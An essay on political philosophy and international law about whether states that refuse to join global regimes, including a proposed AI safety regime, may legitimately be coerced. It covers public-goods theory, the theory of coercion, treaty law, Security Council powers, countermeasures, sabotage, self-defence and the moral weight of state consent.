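# Whether States That Refuse to Join a Global Regime May Legitimately Be Coerced

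## What is a holdout, and what counts as coercing one?

Suppose that nearly every state agrees to limit a dangerous technology, and one state declines. It has broken no promise, because it never made one. The other states fear that their restraint will achieve nothing if that state continues, and they want to make it stop. The rules they have agreed on and the bodies that run them form a regime, and a state that has not joined is a holdout, whatever its reason. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether members may pressure or force a holdout, since both usually start from state consent, a state's own agreement to be bound by a rule.

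The question of whether states may be coerced into joining a global regime arises over climate, disease and nuclear weapons. Proposals for an AI safety regime, which would limit or supervise the development of dangerous AI systems, have made it pressing, because a single developer outside the limits might undo what everyone else's restraint achieves. No such regime yet binds the leading developers, but at least one published draft agreement provides for measures against states that stay out.

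### Global public goods

The members in this story want a global public good, which reaches every state whether or not it contributes and is not used up when one state enjoys it. Economists call these two properties non-excludability and non-rivalry. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, illustrates them with star-gazing in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). One person's view of a meteor shower takes nothing from another's, and nobody can stop either from looking. A fishery on the high seas is different, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone for all the others. Petersen (2015), in *Customary International Law and Public Goods*, classes fisheries as common pool resources but adds that the incentives are usually the same as for public goods, since everyone would like someone else to hold back.

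Inside a state, taxes solve the problem. Petersen notes that every taxpayer contributes to the army and the street lights, however little she values them. Nobody can tax states this way, so they have to cooperate voluntarily or find another way to get reluctant states to contribute.

Non-excludability also limits how members can put pressure on a holdout. They cannot withhold a stable climate from the one country that refuses to help maintain it, so their leverage must come from trade, money, technology or force. Sometimes they can create leverage by making a good excludable, because excludability is partly a matter of choice. UNDP's *Providing global public goods to manage interdependence* (2024) gives the example of television. Anyone with a receiver can watch a broadcast channel, while a cable company serves only its subscribers.

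How much damage one holdout can do depends on how states' contributions combine. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) classifies global public goods on this basis, as Anomaly (2009) explains in a review of it.

Some goods depend on the total effort of all states, and climate is the standard example. Anomaly points out that Monaco emits too little to matter. *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, a commentary published in Resources after the 2007 climate conference in Bali, attributes no more than a quarter of the problem even to the United States or China. A large holdout still does harm, partly because carbon-intensive industries may move there from countries that have acted.

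Other goods need only one country's effort to succeed, so refusals by other countries would hardly matter. For example, one capable country could deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf, and the United States has already shifted the orbit of one in a test.

The supply of a weakest-link good, such as smallpox eradication, depends on the state that does least, so one state's failure can undo the whole effort. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and if health workers had not isolated the patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease might still be spreading.

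A limit on a dangerous technology could resemble either smallpox eradication or climate mitigation. If a single laboratory anywhere could cause the catastrophe, one state's refusal is enough to defeat the regime, as with smallpox. If the danger grows with the number of laboratories, or with the pace of the race between them, members could tolerate a few small holdouts, as with climate. Anyone who wants to coerce a state on the ground that its refusal would defeat the regime needs evidence that a single laboratory could cause the catastrophe.

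### Why states stay out

A state that declined to join may be a free rider, meaning that it values the good but leaves others to provide it. Petersen gives the example of four flatmates and a television. Each understates how much she wants one, hoping the other three will buy it, because she knows they can hardly stop her from watching.

A state that doubts whether others will keep their word may look like a free rider from outside. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of the philosopher David Schmidtz's book *The Limits of Government*, distinguishes this lack of assurance from free riding. Someone who expects a project to fail for lack of funds stays out to avoid wasting her own money, not to profit from other people's. Laboratory experiments suggest that this attitude is common. In the studies that Petersen surveys, most participants gave as long as others did, and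 only a minority never contributed significant amounts. Those participants were individuals playing with an experimenter's money, so the finding applies only loosely to governments.

Or the state may sincerely think the good is not worth its share of the cost. Schmidtz's dissertation, *Public goods and the justification of political authority* (1988), asked what people can legitimately be made to do for public goods. His later book uses the term honest holdouts for people who, as Klosko (1992) puts it in another review, "genuinely do not want the public goods in question at the prescribed price". A state that is an honest holdout may be wrong about the good's worth, but it is not cheating anybody. The label "public good" can hide such disagreement. Anomaly faults Barrett for treating international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when it is unclear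 how many people have any informed opinion about them. A limit on a technology always deprives someone of its benefits, and a state with much to gain from those benefits can in good faith weigh the limit differently.

Some states want the good a regime would provide and accept that they should contribute, but object to the share they are assigned. Anomaly notes that the energy costs of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, would weigh more heavily on household budgets in poorer countries, which had mostly done least to cause the warming. States could object similarly to a limit on a technology if it preserved the lead of those that developed it first.

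Others cannot comply. In 1977 Somalia had a government that could help to eradicate smallpox. That government fell in 1991, and for years afterwards there was hardly any authority that could be asked for such help. UNDP describes weakest-link goods in terms of the country least *able* to contribute, and money and doctors would achieve more in such a country than threats would.

The last kind is the endangering holdout, whose own activity puts other states at serious risk. Its offence, if it commits one, goes beyond failing to help. A state can endanger others without breaking any rule it has accepted. When the respiratory disease SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret and the infection spread abroad. Yet Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods explains that the International Health Regulations of the time required states to report only plague,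 cholera and yellow fever. China had accepted those regulations, so it was not a holdout, but a holdout could do the same with a more dangerous pathogen or machine.

Whether these states may be coerced depends on why each refuses to join. Coercing a free rider makes it contribute to something it wants but is avoiding contributing to, while coercing an honest holdout makes it contribute to other people's project. A state that objects to unfair terms would join on better ones, so the members have to explain why they did not offer them. Barrett (1999) likewise argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions can be acceptable only against free riders, not against nonparticipants as such, because some countries damage the environment but have no interest in protecting it, and forcing them to cut their emissions would not necessarily be fair.

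That seems right for an honest holdout that only declines to contribute. It is much harder to accept when the holdout's activity may kill people abroad, because its honesty does not reduce the harm to them.

Any such rule is also hard to apply. A free rider has an incentive to pose as an honest holdout, as Klosko objected to Schmidtz. A government may also have several reasons for refusing at once, such as building the technology itself, thinking the risk small, and resenting the terms. Members will often have to guess at motives, and they have a better chance of observing what a state is building than of finding out whether it is sincere.

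### From persuasion to armed force

Members that want a holdout to join can use measures that escalate from persuasion and payment through exclusion, trade penalties, sanctions on assets and travel, and sabotage to armed force. Where in this range does coercion begin?

In the encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes two ways of coercing people. Force acts on them directly, as when a jailer locks a door. A threat leaves the victim a choice but attaches harm to refusal, as when a robber demands "your money or your life." Offers also aim to change what people do, but most theorists think they do not coerce. The usual test is whether the person would be made worse off for refusing, which makes the proposal a threat, or better off for agreeing, which makes it an offer.

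Whether someone is made worse off depends on the point of comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the discussion, called this the baseline and saw that it could be either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning promises one day to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with the slave's normal day, but a threat compared with what the slave has a right to.

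Suppose a member state has sold advanced computer chips to the holdout for years and announces that it will stop unless the holdout joins. This is a threat if the baseline is the normal course of trade. If the baseline is instead what the holdout could rightfully claim, a seller that had promised to keep supplying chips is threatening to take away something the holdout had a right to, while one that was always free to stop is withholding a favour.

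Philosophers do not agree on a single baseline for judging coercion for every purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thinks the choice depends on what is at issue. Here the issue is what members may do to a holdout, which favours a moral baseline, set by what the holdout is entitled to. Coercion then means making a state comply by force, or by threatening to leave it worse off than that baseline. Exclusion means withholding benefits from a holdout that the members are free to withhold.

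If a moral baseline counts only wrongful threats as coercion, "justified coercion" is a contradiction in terms, and the question of whether holdouts may legitimately be coerced cannot arise. Yet a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" surely coerces, and rightly. Kiener describes a less demanding view that avoids this problem, on which it is enough that the threatened act is of a kind that would *normally* wrong its target, even if it does not do so in the case at hand. Normally nobody may shoot a person or bomb a country, so the officer and a state that threatens to bomb a holdout both coerce, and whether either has a good enough reason remains open.

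| Measure | What members do | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion and payment | Argue, or offer money and technology for joining | Normally not; a refusal leaves the holdout where it was |
| Exclusion | Keep their own aid, research or privileges for members | Not if they were free to withhold them |
| Trade penalties | Tax or ban the holdout's goods | Depends on whether the holdout had a claim to the trade |
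| Sanctions on assets and travel | Freeze the holdout's money abroad; refuse visas to its officials | A freeze usually is, since the money belongs to the holdout; a refused visa often is not |
| Sabotage | Secretly damage laboratories, computers or supplies | Yes, by force |
| Armed force | Blockade, strike or invade | Yes |

People will argue most about whether trade restrictions are coercive. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with states outside it, and Barrett thought it fairly obvious that this violates the principle of non-discrimination in the world's main trade agreement. If so, a holdout that belonged to the trade agreement had a claim to equal treatment, and the penalty coerced it. A holdout outside both agreements had no such claim, so an identical ban might only have excluded it. A population also plausibly has a claim to food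 and medicine, whatever treaties its government has signed.

Exclusion can become coercion. David Zimmerman, whom Kiener discusses, argues that even an offer coerces if whoever makes it actively blocks the alternatives, as when someone offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from finding another. Members who refuse to sell chips to a holdout are excluding it. If they also press every other supplier to refuse, and then offer chips in return for a signature, Zimmerman's argument applies to them. Coercion can also invalidate consent, so a government that signs under duress may not have given state consent in any sense that matters.

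The top two rungs also differ from the rest because they can work without the target deciding to comply. Sabotage, for example, can stop an endangering holdout's laboratory, but it is nearly useless against a free rider that is only keeping its money, because there is no facility to destroy.

### Legitimacy, permission and authority

Legitimacy here means the moral standing to rule or to enforce. People also use the word for legality and for acceptance, but an institution or policy can have any one of these without the others. Governments tolerated the Montreal sanctions despite their doubtful legality. When Barrett wrote, no country had complained about them to the World Trade Organization, although he believed that they broke its rules. The United Nations Security Council has legal power to bind states, yet critics often question the legitimacy of its decisions because of the imbalance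 in its voting structure, as the International Task Force on Global Public Goods records. Even legality and acceptance together do not establish moral standing, since slave owners once had both.

Moral standing can be weaker or stronger. If the members would do no wrong in disabling the holdout's most dangerous laboratory, they have a permission to coerce. That permission alone does not oblige the holdout to pay dues to them, admit their inspectors to its other laboratories or accept their next ruling. Similarly, a passer-by may take a drunk driver's car keys without gaining authority over his other decisions.

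Members would need authority to give a holdout orders that it has a duty to obey. Klosko, in *Fixed Content of Political Obligations*, describes authority as a state's right to substitute its judgement for that of its subjects in various areas. Danger does not automatically give anyone that right. Schmidtz had argued that an emerging state may stop individuals from punishing wrongdoers in ways that put bystanders at risk. Klosko replied that even if this is so, Schmidtz had not explained what gives the state the right to impose its own estimate of the risk on those individuals. A regime's members face the same problem with an honest holdout that disputes how dangerous the technology is. Even if they are right about the technology, they still owe the holdout's government a reason why their reading of the evidence should bind it.

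## What may lawfully be done to a state that never agreed?

Under international law, the members of a regime cannot bind a holdout simply by agreeing among themselves. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 treaty on how states make and end treaties, provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (any state outside the treaty) without its consent. The legal commentary *Article 34* bases this rule on the sovereignty and independence of states.

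The parties to a treaty can give a third state rights more easily than they can impose obligations on it. Under Article 35, they can create an obligation for a third state only if that state expressly accepts it in writing. If they offer it a right, Article 36 lets them presume that it agrees until it indicates otherwise.

The Convention also limits how members may obtain a signature. Article 52 voids any treaty obtained by a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted the article to cover economic and political pressure too. Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A government that signs to end a trade embargo has therefore probably given legally valid consent, even if a philosopher would say it signed under duress.

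### Rules that bind without a signature

Article 38 does not prevent a treaty rule from binding outsiders as customary law, which consists of the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. As Meyer (2014) notes in *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance*, custom can bind states without their express consent, and a state that wants to escape a new customary rule faces a very high burden. It must have objected openly while the rule was forming and continued to object ever since, which makes it a persistent objector. Even a persistent objector is bound by the few peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart.

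It is difficult for a treaty rule to become custom that binds states outside the treaty. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that a rule from a 1958 convention on the continental shelf bound West Germany, which had signed the convention but never ratified it. In 1969 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected their argument. For the rule to become custom, the court required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affected. If only a few states can build a dangerous technology and one of them stays out of a treaty restricting it, that state's refusal is strong evidence that no custom has formed.

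Members of a treaty sometimes try to establish its rules as customary law. Meyer's example is the United States' model investment treaty, whose parties declare that its rules on expropriation are already customary law. The treaty binds the two parties anyway, so the declaration mainly affects other states. A regime limiting a technology could include a similar clause, though a holdout could respond by objecting.

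Customary international law currently sets no general limit on how dangerous a technology a state may build. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its level of armaments. Customary law does require every state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm abroad. An arbitration tribunal applied this principle in 1941 to a Canadian smelter whose fumes had damaged land in the United States.

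In July 2025, in an opinion requested by the General Assembly, the Court held that the duty applies to climate change, even where one state's share of the harm is hard to identify. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct damage across a border, and not a cumulative process to which every country contributes.

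The duty requires due diligence, so a state must use the means reasonably available to it but need not succeed. It has to regulate private companies as well as its own agencies, assess the risks, and notify and consult other states where appropriate. The more probable and serious the harm, the more care the state must take. The Court also expects more of rich and technically capable states than of poor ones.

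The opinion also covers states outside the climate treaties, which matters more since the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement. A non-party may fulfil its customary duties by co-operating with the parties in a way equivalent to membership. Otherwise it must show that its policies meet those duties, which a party that complies with the treaties has already largely shown. All states must also try in good faith to find some form of collective action. A state that refused even to negotiate might therefore break the law, while one that negotiated seriously and then declined to sign might not.

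The opinion would give members only limited help in using the same duty against a holdout with a dangerous laboratory. It is not binding, and it concerns the environment. The Court called the risk to the climate "indisputably established", relying on decades of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A holdout could honestly reply that experts on its own technology disagree much more. It could also keep its laboratory running under strict supervision and claim that it had shown due diligence. The duty therefore supports a demand for safeguards, warnings and consultation better than a demand that the holdout accept the members' particular limit.

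### The Security Council as a lawmaker

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles, so far as peace and security require. Lawyers used to argue about whether this bound non-members or only the UN itself. The dispute has lost most of its importance now that 193 states have joined. A state that rejects a new regime is almost certainly a UN member and so has already agreed, under Article 25, to carry out the Security Council's decisions.

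Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. A state can therefore be bound by a decision it opposed or had no vote on, having consented only by joining the UN. Such powers are unusual. Apart from Chapter VII, Meyer's main example of a formal power to bind dissenters is the Montreal Protocol's procedure for technical adjustments.

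For decades the Council used Chapter VII on particular conflicts and countries. After the attacks of September 2001 it began to make general rules. Resolution 1540, which it adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires all states to pass and enforce laws that bar terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control exports. The resolution names no country and has no end date. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected to fifteen states legislating for the world, but voted in favour. More than fifty governments had spoken in an open debate before the vote.

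Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can impose a rule on every state without asking each one to sign. But its drafters avoided the hardest part of the subject, governments' own arsenals. The resolution targets private groups and expressly preserves existing rights and duties under the main weapons treaties. India, Israel and Pakistan could comply with it and still stay outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is a good precedent for a resolution obliging all states to license and inspect private laboratories, but a poor one for making a government give up its own programme.

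The veto is a more serious limit. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each block such a decision, whether it targets them or a friendly state. The Council therefore could not coerce the two countries with the leading AI developers, the United States and China, into an AI safety regime.

### Unfriendly acts and countermeasures

If none of these routes works, the holdout has broken no rule binding on it. Members may still resort to retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation, and they do not have to show that the holdout did anything wrong. They may recall their ambassadors, end voluntary aid, refuse visas and stop selling goods that they never promised to sell.

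Retorsion can do serious harm. In the 1980s the United States cut off aid to Nicaragua, reduced the quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90 per cent and then imposed a trade embargo. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that none of these measures breached the customary ban on intervention, because a state need not go on trading with another unless it has undertaken to. But it found that the embargo violated a commercial treaty between the two countries.

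Countermeasures go further, because they are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty or freezing a government's assets, taken in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on State Responsibility. A state must normally call on the wrongdoer to comply and offer to negotiate before it acts. The measures must be proportionate, must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Because countermeasures require a prior breach, members may not take them against a holdout that has broken no rule binding on it. If members act in the mistaken belief that it has, they break the law themselves.

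A holdout that neglects its duty to prevent serious harm commits a breach, but only the injured state has a clear right to take countermeasures. Article 48 lets other states invoke the breach as well if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole. The Court treated the duty to protect the climate as such an obligation, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*. States that have suffered no special injury may therefore demand that the wrongdoer stop and make good the damage to those it has harmed.

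It is unsettled whether they may also take countermeasures. Article 54 preserves their right to take "lawful measures", a phrase the Commission chose because it could not agree that these included countermeasures. Governments have since become bolder. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, states that Russia had not attacked immobilised about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, which many lawyers regard as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf. But they were responding to an invasion, which is among the clearest breaches of international law. Their action gives little support to freezing the assets of a state that has failed to supervise a laboratory properly, and none to freezing those of a state that has merely declined to sign.

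### Intervention and sabotage

The ban on intervention protects a holdout from some kinds of pressure short of force. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen explain in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that an unlawful intervention must be coercive and must concern matters that a state has the right to decide for itself. Whether to join a treaty is plainly such a matter. But the Nicaragua judgment shows that "coercive" has a narrow meaning here, since even a trade embargo did not qualify.

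Corn and Jensen asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage China's AI development by corrupting the data on which Chinese systems train. They thought such an operation unlikely to count as a use of force. It might be an unlawful intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, but they argued that a carefully designed operation could avoid this. They did not recommend such an operation, and they admitted that there is little state practice on the question.

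Their argument works better for slowing a competitor down than for enforcing a regime. Members who sabotage a holdout's programme to make it accept their limit are trying to control its policy, which the ban on intervention forbids. Such sabotage may also violate the holdout's sovereignty. France, Germany and several other governments hold that a cyber operation with harmful effects on another state's territory can do so even if it falls short of intervention, but Britain denies that any such separate rule exists. Until governments settle this, members who want to sabotage a law-abiding holdout have at best a disputed legal case. Sabotage that blows up a building or kills people would much more clearly be a use of force.

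### Force before an attack

Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against one another. In the Lieber Institute article, Corn and Jensen list three exceptions: the consent of the state concerned, authorisation by the Security Council under Chapter VII, and self-defence. A holdout is very unlikely to consent to an attack on its own laboratory. The Council may authorise force against a state that has broken no earlier rule, because it need only find a threat to the peace, but any permanent member can veto the resolution. Regime members that cannot get a resolution have to rely on self-defence.

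Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, a state must wait until an attack has begun. Many governments and lawyers accept that it may also act against an imminent attack. They often cite the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was instant and overwhelming and left no time for deliberation.

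The US National Security Strategy of 2002 argued for a looser standard. It claimed that when terrorists or hostile states might use weapons of mass destruction without warning, a threatened state may have to act even if the time and place of the attack are uncertain. A panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General rejected this view in 2004. It accepted force against an imminent attack, but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that if one state may strike whenever it judges a danger to be growing, every other state may too. The Council had taken a similar position in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

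Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. That seems right for research in general. A broader definition of imminence would not solve the whole problem, because the members of a safety regime may mainly fear an accident, such as the escape of a pathogen or a loss of control over an AI system. An accident is not an armed attack, however many people it kills. The law of self-defence deals with hostile states and is poorly suited to dangers that come from carelessness or bad luck.

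The plea of necessity fits such dangers better. Under Article 25 of the Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea does not depend on anyone else's wrongdoing, so members could in principle use it against a holdout that had broken no rule. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker, outside British territorial waters to burn off oil that threatened the coast. No government protested, and the Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity.

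But the conditions for pleading necessity are strict. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and necessity cannot excuse force that violates a peremptory norm, as an invasion would. The peril must also be well established. The International Court rejected Hungary's plea in 1997 because the dangers it feared from a dam project on the Danube were too uncertain, though the court accepted that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain to arrive. Members facing a plausible but disputed catastrophe would struggle to meet that test. Necessity might excuse a broken trade promise or a limited cyber operation if the evidence were very strong, but it would be a weak defence for bombing a working laboratory in a foreign city.

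### How governments get around consent

A law-abiding holdout is less safe than these rules might suggest, because powerful states can often make outsiders follow a rule without claiming that it binds them. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined how far this had gone in three fields where states needed to co-operate but disagreed about how: antitrust law, climate change and the financing of terrorism. He chose them because he expected the pressure on consent to be strongest there. Krisch quotes the economist William Nordhaus, who had called the requirement of unanimity "a recipe for inaction". Many lawyers expected majority voting in international bodies to replace it.

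After early attempts at a global antitrust agreement faltered, the United States acted alone. In 1945 an American court held that the country's antitrust law covered conduct abroad that was meant to affect US imports and did affect them. The European Union later adopted a similar approach. Other governments protested, but their companies could not give up either market. Negotiations on a worldwide agreement failed in 2003, partly, Krisch argues, because the Americans and Europeans already had much of what they needed.

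On climate, small groups of states took over some of the work of the universal conference. At Copenhagen in 2009, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa wrote an accord among themselves, and 114 countries quickly signed up. Some of the excluded governments called it a coup against the United Nations. The conference only "took note" of the text, which was not binding. The European Union also began to charge foreign airlines for emissions from flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. It suspended the measure for a time, but threatened to bring it back if international talks made too little progress.

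Terrorist financing produced the strongest pressure. Only four states had ratified the treaty on the subject by September 2001. The Security Council then made most of its provisions compulsory for all UN members. The Financial Action Task Force, a club created by the leading industrial countries, blacklisted non-members such as Nauru and the Seychelles, which then faced measures as mild as a warning to banks or as severe as a ban on transactions with the members' financial markets. The club's standards were formally only recommendations, but most of the targets felt they had to comply. The chairman of the club's Caribbean counterpart complained that a handful of states had usurped "the right to dictate standards to the rest of the world".

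Krisch concluded that formal law had kept much of its consensual character, but that informal and unilateral governance increasingly bypassed it. Apart from the Security Council's new powers, he found few direct attacks on consent. Treaties still bound only their parties, but powerful states relied on them less and softened the result by consulting outsiders more. He called this conclusion tentative, and because the three fields he studied were chosen for the pressure on them, they cannot show how common the pattern is. They do suggest when pressure on outsiders works. In antitrust and terrorist financing, foreign companies and governments gave way largely because they needed a market or a banking system that the insiders controlled. Krisch found unilateral pressure much less effective on climate, where emissions come from far more kinds of actors and foreign governments cannot easily reach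 most of them. Pressure should therefore work best on small and dependent states, since a holdout with its own large market, banks and chip factories has much less reason to comply.

### What legality can settle

The blacklisting of Nauru may have broken no rule, but that does not answer the complaint from the Caribbean. Members may also lawfully end aid that a hungry population depends on, unless they have promised to continue it. Conversely, the law can forbid what morality might permit. If one permanent member blocked action against a laboratory whose failure could kill millions, an outside strike to prevent an accident would still be illegal. Whether the danger could justify the strike anyway is a moral question that members could not answer by citing the Charter.

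Legality still carries some moral weight. Treaty promises help set the moral baseline for judging coercion, because countries rely on them when they build factories and sign contracts. Legal procedures such as notice, negotiation and a court ruling also give the holdout a chance to show that the members have misjudged the danger.

But the law does not explain why a state's consent should matter. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention gives the same protection to a democracy whose voters rejected a treaty in a referendum as to a dictatorship that never asked its people. The Convention neither supports nor refutes the view that only the democracy's refusal deserves respect.

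## Why should a state's refusal count?

Whether a dictatorship has the same moral claim as a democracy to refuse a treaty depends on why state consent matters. Defenders of requiring consent give several reasons, which differ in whom the requirement is meant to protect and in when they fail.

### Is a state like a person?

A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would do her good. By analogy, a group of states may not impose a rule on another state that has refused it.

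The analogy between a state that refuses a treaty and a patient who refuses surgery is weak. The philosopher Charles Beitz objected that states lack the "unity of consciousness" that persons have (quoted in Stilz 2024, *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*). The patient also bears most of the consequences of her refusal, while a government decides mainly for other people, many of whom may disagree with it and some of whom live abroad.

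People can also have moral obligations that they refuse to accept, such as the duty to help someone in need, as Estlund (2005) observes in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. Defenders of consent usually make a narrower claim, that nobody has to obey another person's orders without having agreed to do so. David Hume supported this claim by pointing out that people are nearly equal in strength and intelligence. Estlund replies that such equality refutes only the idea that some people are born to command. Hume's premise is also false among states, since the United States has over twenty thousand times as many people as Nauru.

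### A people's self-determination

A better argument starts from the people inside the state. Stilz thinks individuals have a strong interest in avoiding "alien coercion", which is rule by a power that takes no account of their judgements and values. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 American election, but she accepted the constitution under which George W. Bush won, so she could see reasons to accept his government that she would not have had if a foreign army had installed him. A state's right to run its own affairs protects this relationship between citizens and their government. The state holds the right as a body, much as a university owns its buildings although no professor or student owns a share of them.

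The argument protects a state only if the state respects basic rights and represents its citizens, and it covers only choices compatible with other peoples' self-determination. A people may, for example, choose between a monarchy and a republic, or nationalise its mines. Stilz argues that a rich country may not keep its emissions so high that small islands become uninhabitable, because the islanders would lose their homes and perhaps their own self-government.

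A dictator therefore cannot appeal to self-determination on his own behalf. This does not entitle foreigners to take over his role, because his citizens have not accepted foreign rule either. Stilz wants surrogate representatives, such as civil society groups, to speak for these citizens when states make global rules. Choosing them would be difficult, because when a dictator silences his opponents, it is hard to find out whom his people would pick.

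The philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a more practical argument for leaving decisions with states. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake* (2016), he hopes for something like a world federation in the distant future, but thinks states are still the most capable and accountable institutions available. Their parliaments, courts and welfare systems took a long time to develop, and outsiders who imposed rules on states might damage these institutions. Part of this argument also applies to undemocratic states. A dictatorship may run good hospitals, and wrecking its administration would hurt patients. But this is mainly a reason to choose carefully how to coerce a state, and it is a weak objection to a modest tariff.

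### Weak states and strong ones

Consent also gives weak states something to bargain with. In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) opposes the current emphasis on consent but illustrates this advantage with the example of a river. If the law allows an upstream state to pollute, the downstream state has to persuade or pay it to stop, so the right to refuse is valuable even to a state that eventually agrees.

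Powerful states can still obtain agreement by making refusal too damaging. In the 1990s developing countries accepted TRIPs, an agreement that required stronger protection for patents and other intellectual property. Guzman offers two interpretations. In the more favorable one, they accepted rules they disliked in return for access to rich countries' markets, and both sides gained. In the other, rich countries replaced the old trading system with the World Trade Organization and made TRIPs a condition of entry. In that case, developing countries could not keep the old system, so their acceptance is not evidence that they gained.

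Pressure does not always cancel consent. *Consenting is not willing* argues that consent can be valid even if it is reluctant, and most hard bargains involve some reluctance. Christiano requires more than the absence of force and deception. He thinks states should negotiate fairly, ideally with power in proportion to their populations and to what they have at stake, though he concedes that this is out of reach while wealth is so unequal. He suggests that open multilateral conferences might help, because rich governments dislike being seen to bully poor ones, and that coalitions of poor countries that work rather like trade unions might help too.

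Pressure casts more doubt on a state's consent than on its refusal. A government may sign a treaty it considers harmful because it fears losing a market. One that keeps refusing under the same pressure is accepting losses, which is some evidence that its objection is sincere. It is weaker evidence of what the population wants, since a dictator can make his subjects bear those losses.

### Disagreement and experiment

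Governments often disagree for respectable reasons. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making. Dissolving the Paradox*, starts from the apparent paradox that reasonable disagreement pervades international law-making, yet no state incurs an obligation without agreeing to it. She argues that the disagreement itself justifies requiring state consent. If well-informed people can differ about a rule, a majority of states has no obvious right to decide the matter for everyone.

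Christiano adds that nobody knows for certain how best to end global poverty, so a state that doubts one plan should be free to refuse it and try another. This argument applies to autocracies too, because they may find a policy that works, though outsiders will have more trouble checking their results.

The case for letting states experiment depends on everyone else being able to survive a failure. States can run different anti-poverty programmes side by side for decades. But if one state's safety rules for a lethal pathogen are worse than its neighbours', the neighbours may not learn this until an epidemic reaches them.

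Some rules also work only when everybody follows the same ones. Christiano gives the example of traffic rules, where a group that adopts a better set on its own will cause accidents. His example for states is standards for determining borders, because rival standards could lead to war.

### A veto for every state

Lister (2011), in *The Legitimating Role of Consent in International Law*, argues that actual consent has a limited but important role in making international law legitimate. He draws on John Locke, who held that legitimate government rests on the agreement of the people it rules. Hardly anyone has agreed to live under their government, which is a familiar difficulty for Locke. Lister argues that cooperation between states differs enough from cooperation within them to make actual consent both possible and appropriate for much of international law. He makes an exception for peremptory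 norms, narrowly understood, which others may enforce without a state's consent.

Actual consent is possible among states, because there are only about two hundred governments and they regularly sign treaties. Requiring it also seems appropriate for an ordinary treaty on trade or extradition, which a state can decline without much effect on anyone else. The requirement is harder to defend for a global public good, because one state's refusal may deprive all the others of that good.

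Guzman thinks lawyers overrate consent. States may comply better with rules they have accepted, but he argues that compliance is not valuable in itself. Everyone would comply with a law requiring people to breathe oxygen, and it would achieve nothing. Armies break the ban on war crimes in almost every war, but the ban is still worth having if it prevents some of those crimes. Consent may also seem to make rules legitimate, but Guzman replies that within a country, most people would think it undemocratic if any small group could block a law.

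The third argument, which Guzman takes more seriously, is that when every state agrees to a rule, their agreement is the best available evidence that the rule benefits all of them. He admits that this evidence is poor where governments do not represent their people, but thinks the international system has to accept those governments as representatives unless it is willing to investigate how they work. He mainly objects that giving every state a veto also blocks rules that would do much more good than harm.

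He illustrates this with a polluting state and its neighbour. Suppose cleaner factories would cost the polluter 60 and save the neighbour 100. Economists call this a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, because the winners gain more than the losers lose. It is not a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A polluter with a veto will refuse, and the two countries together will forgo a net gain of 40.

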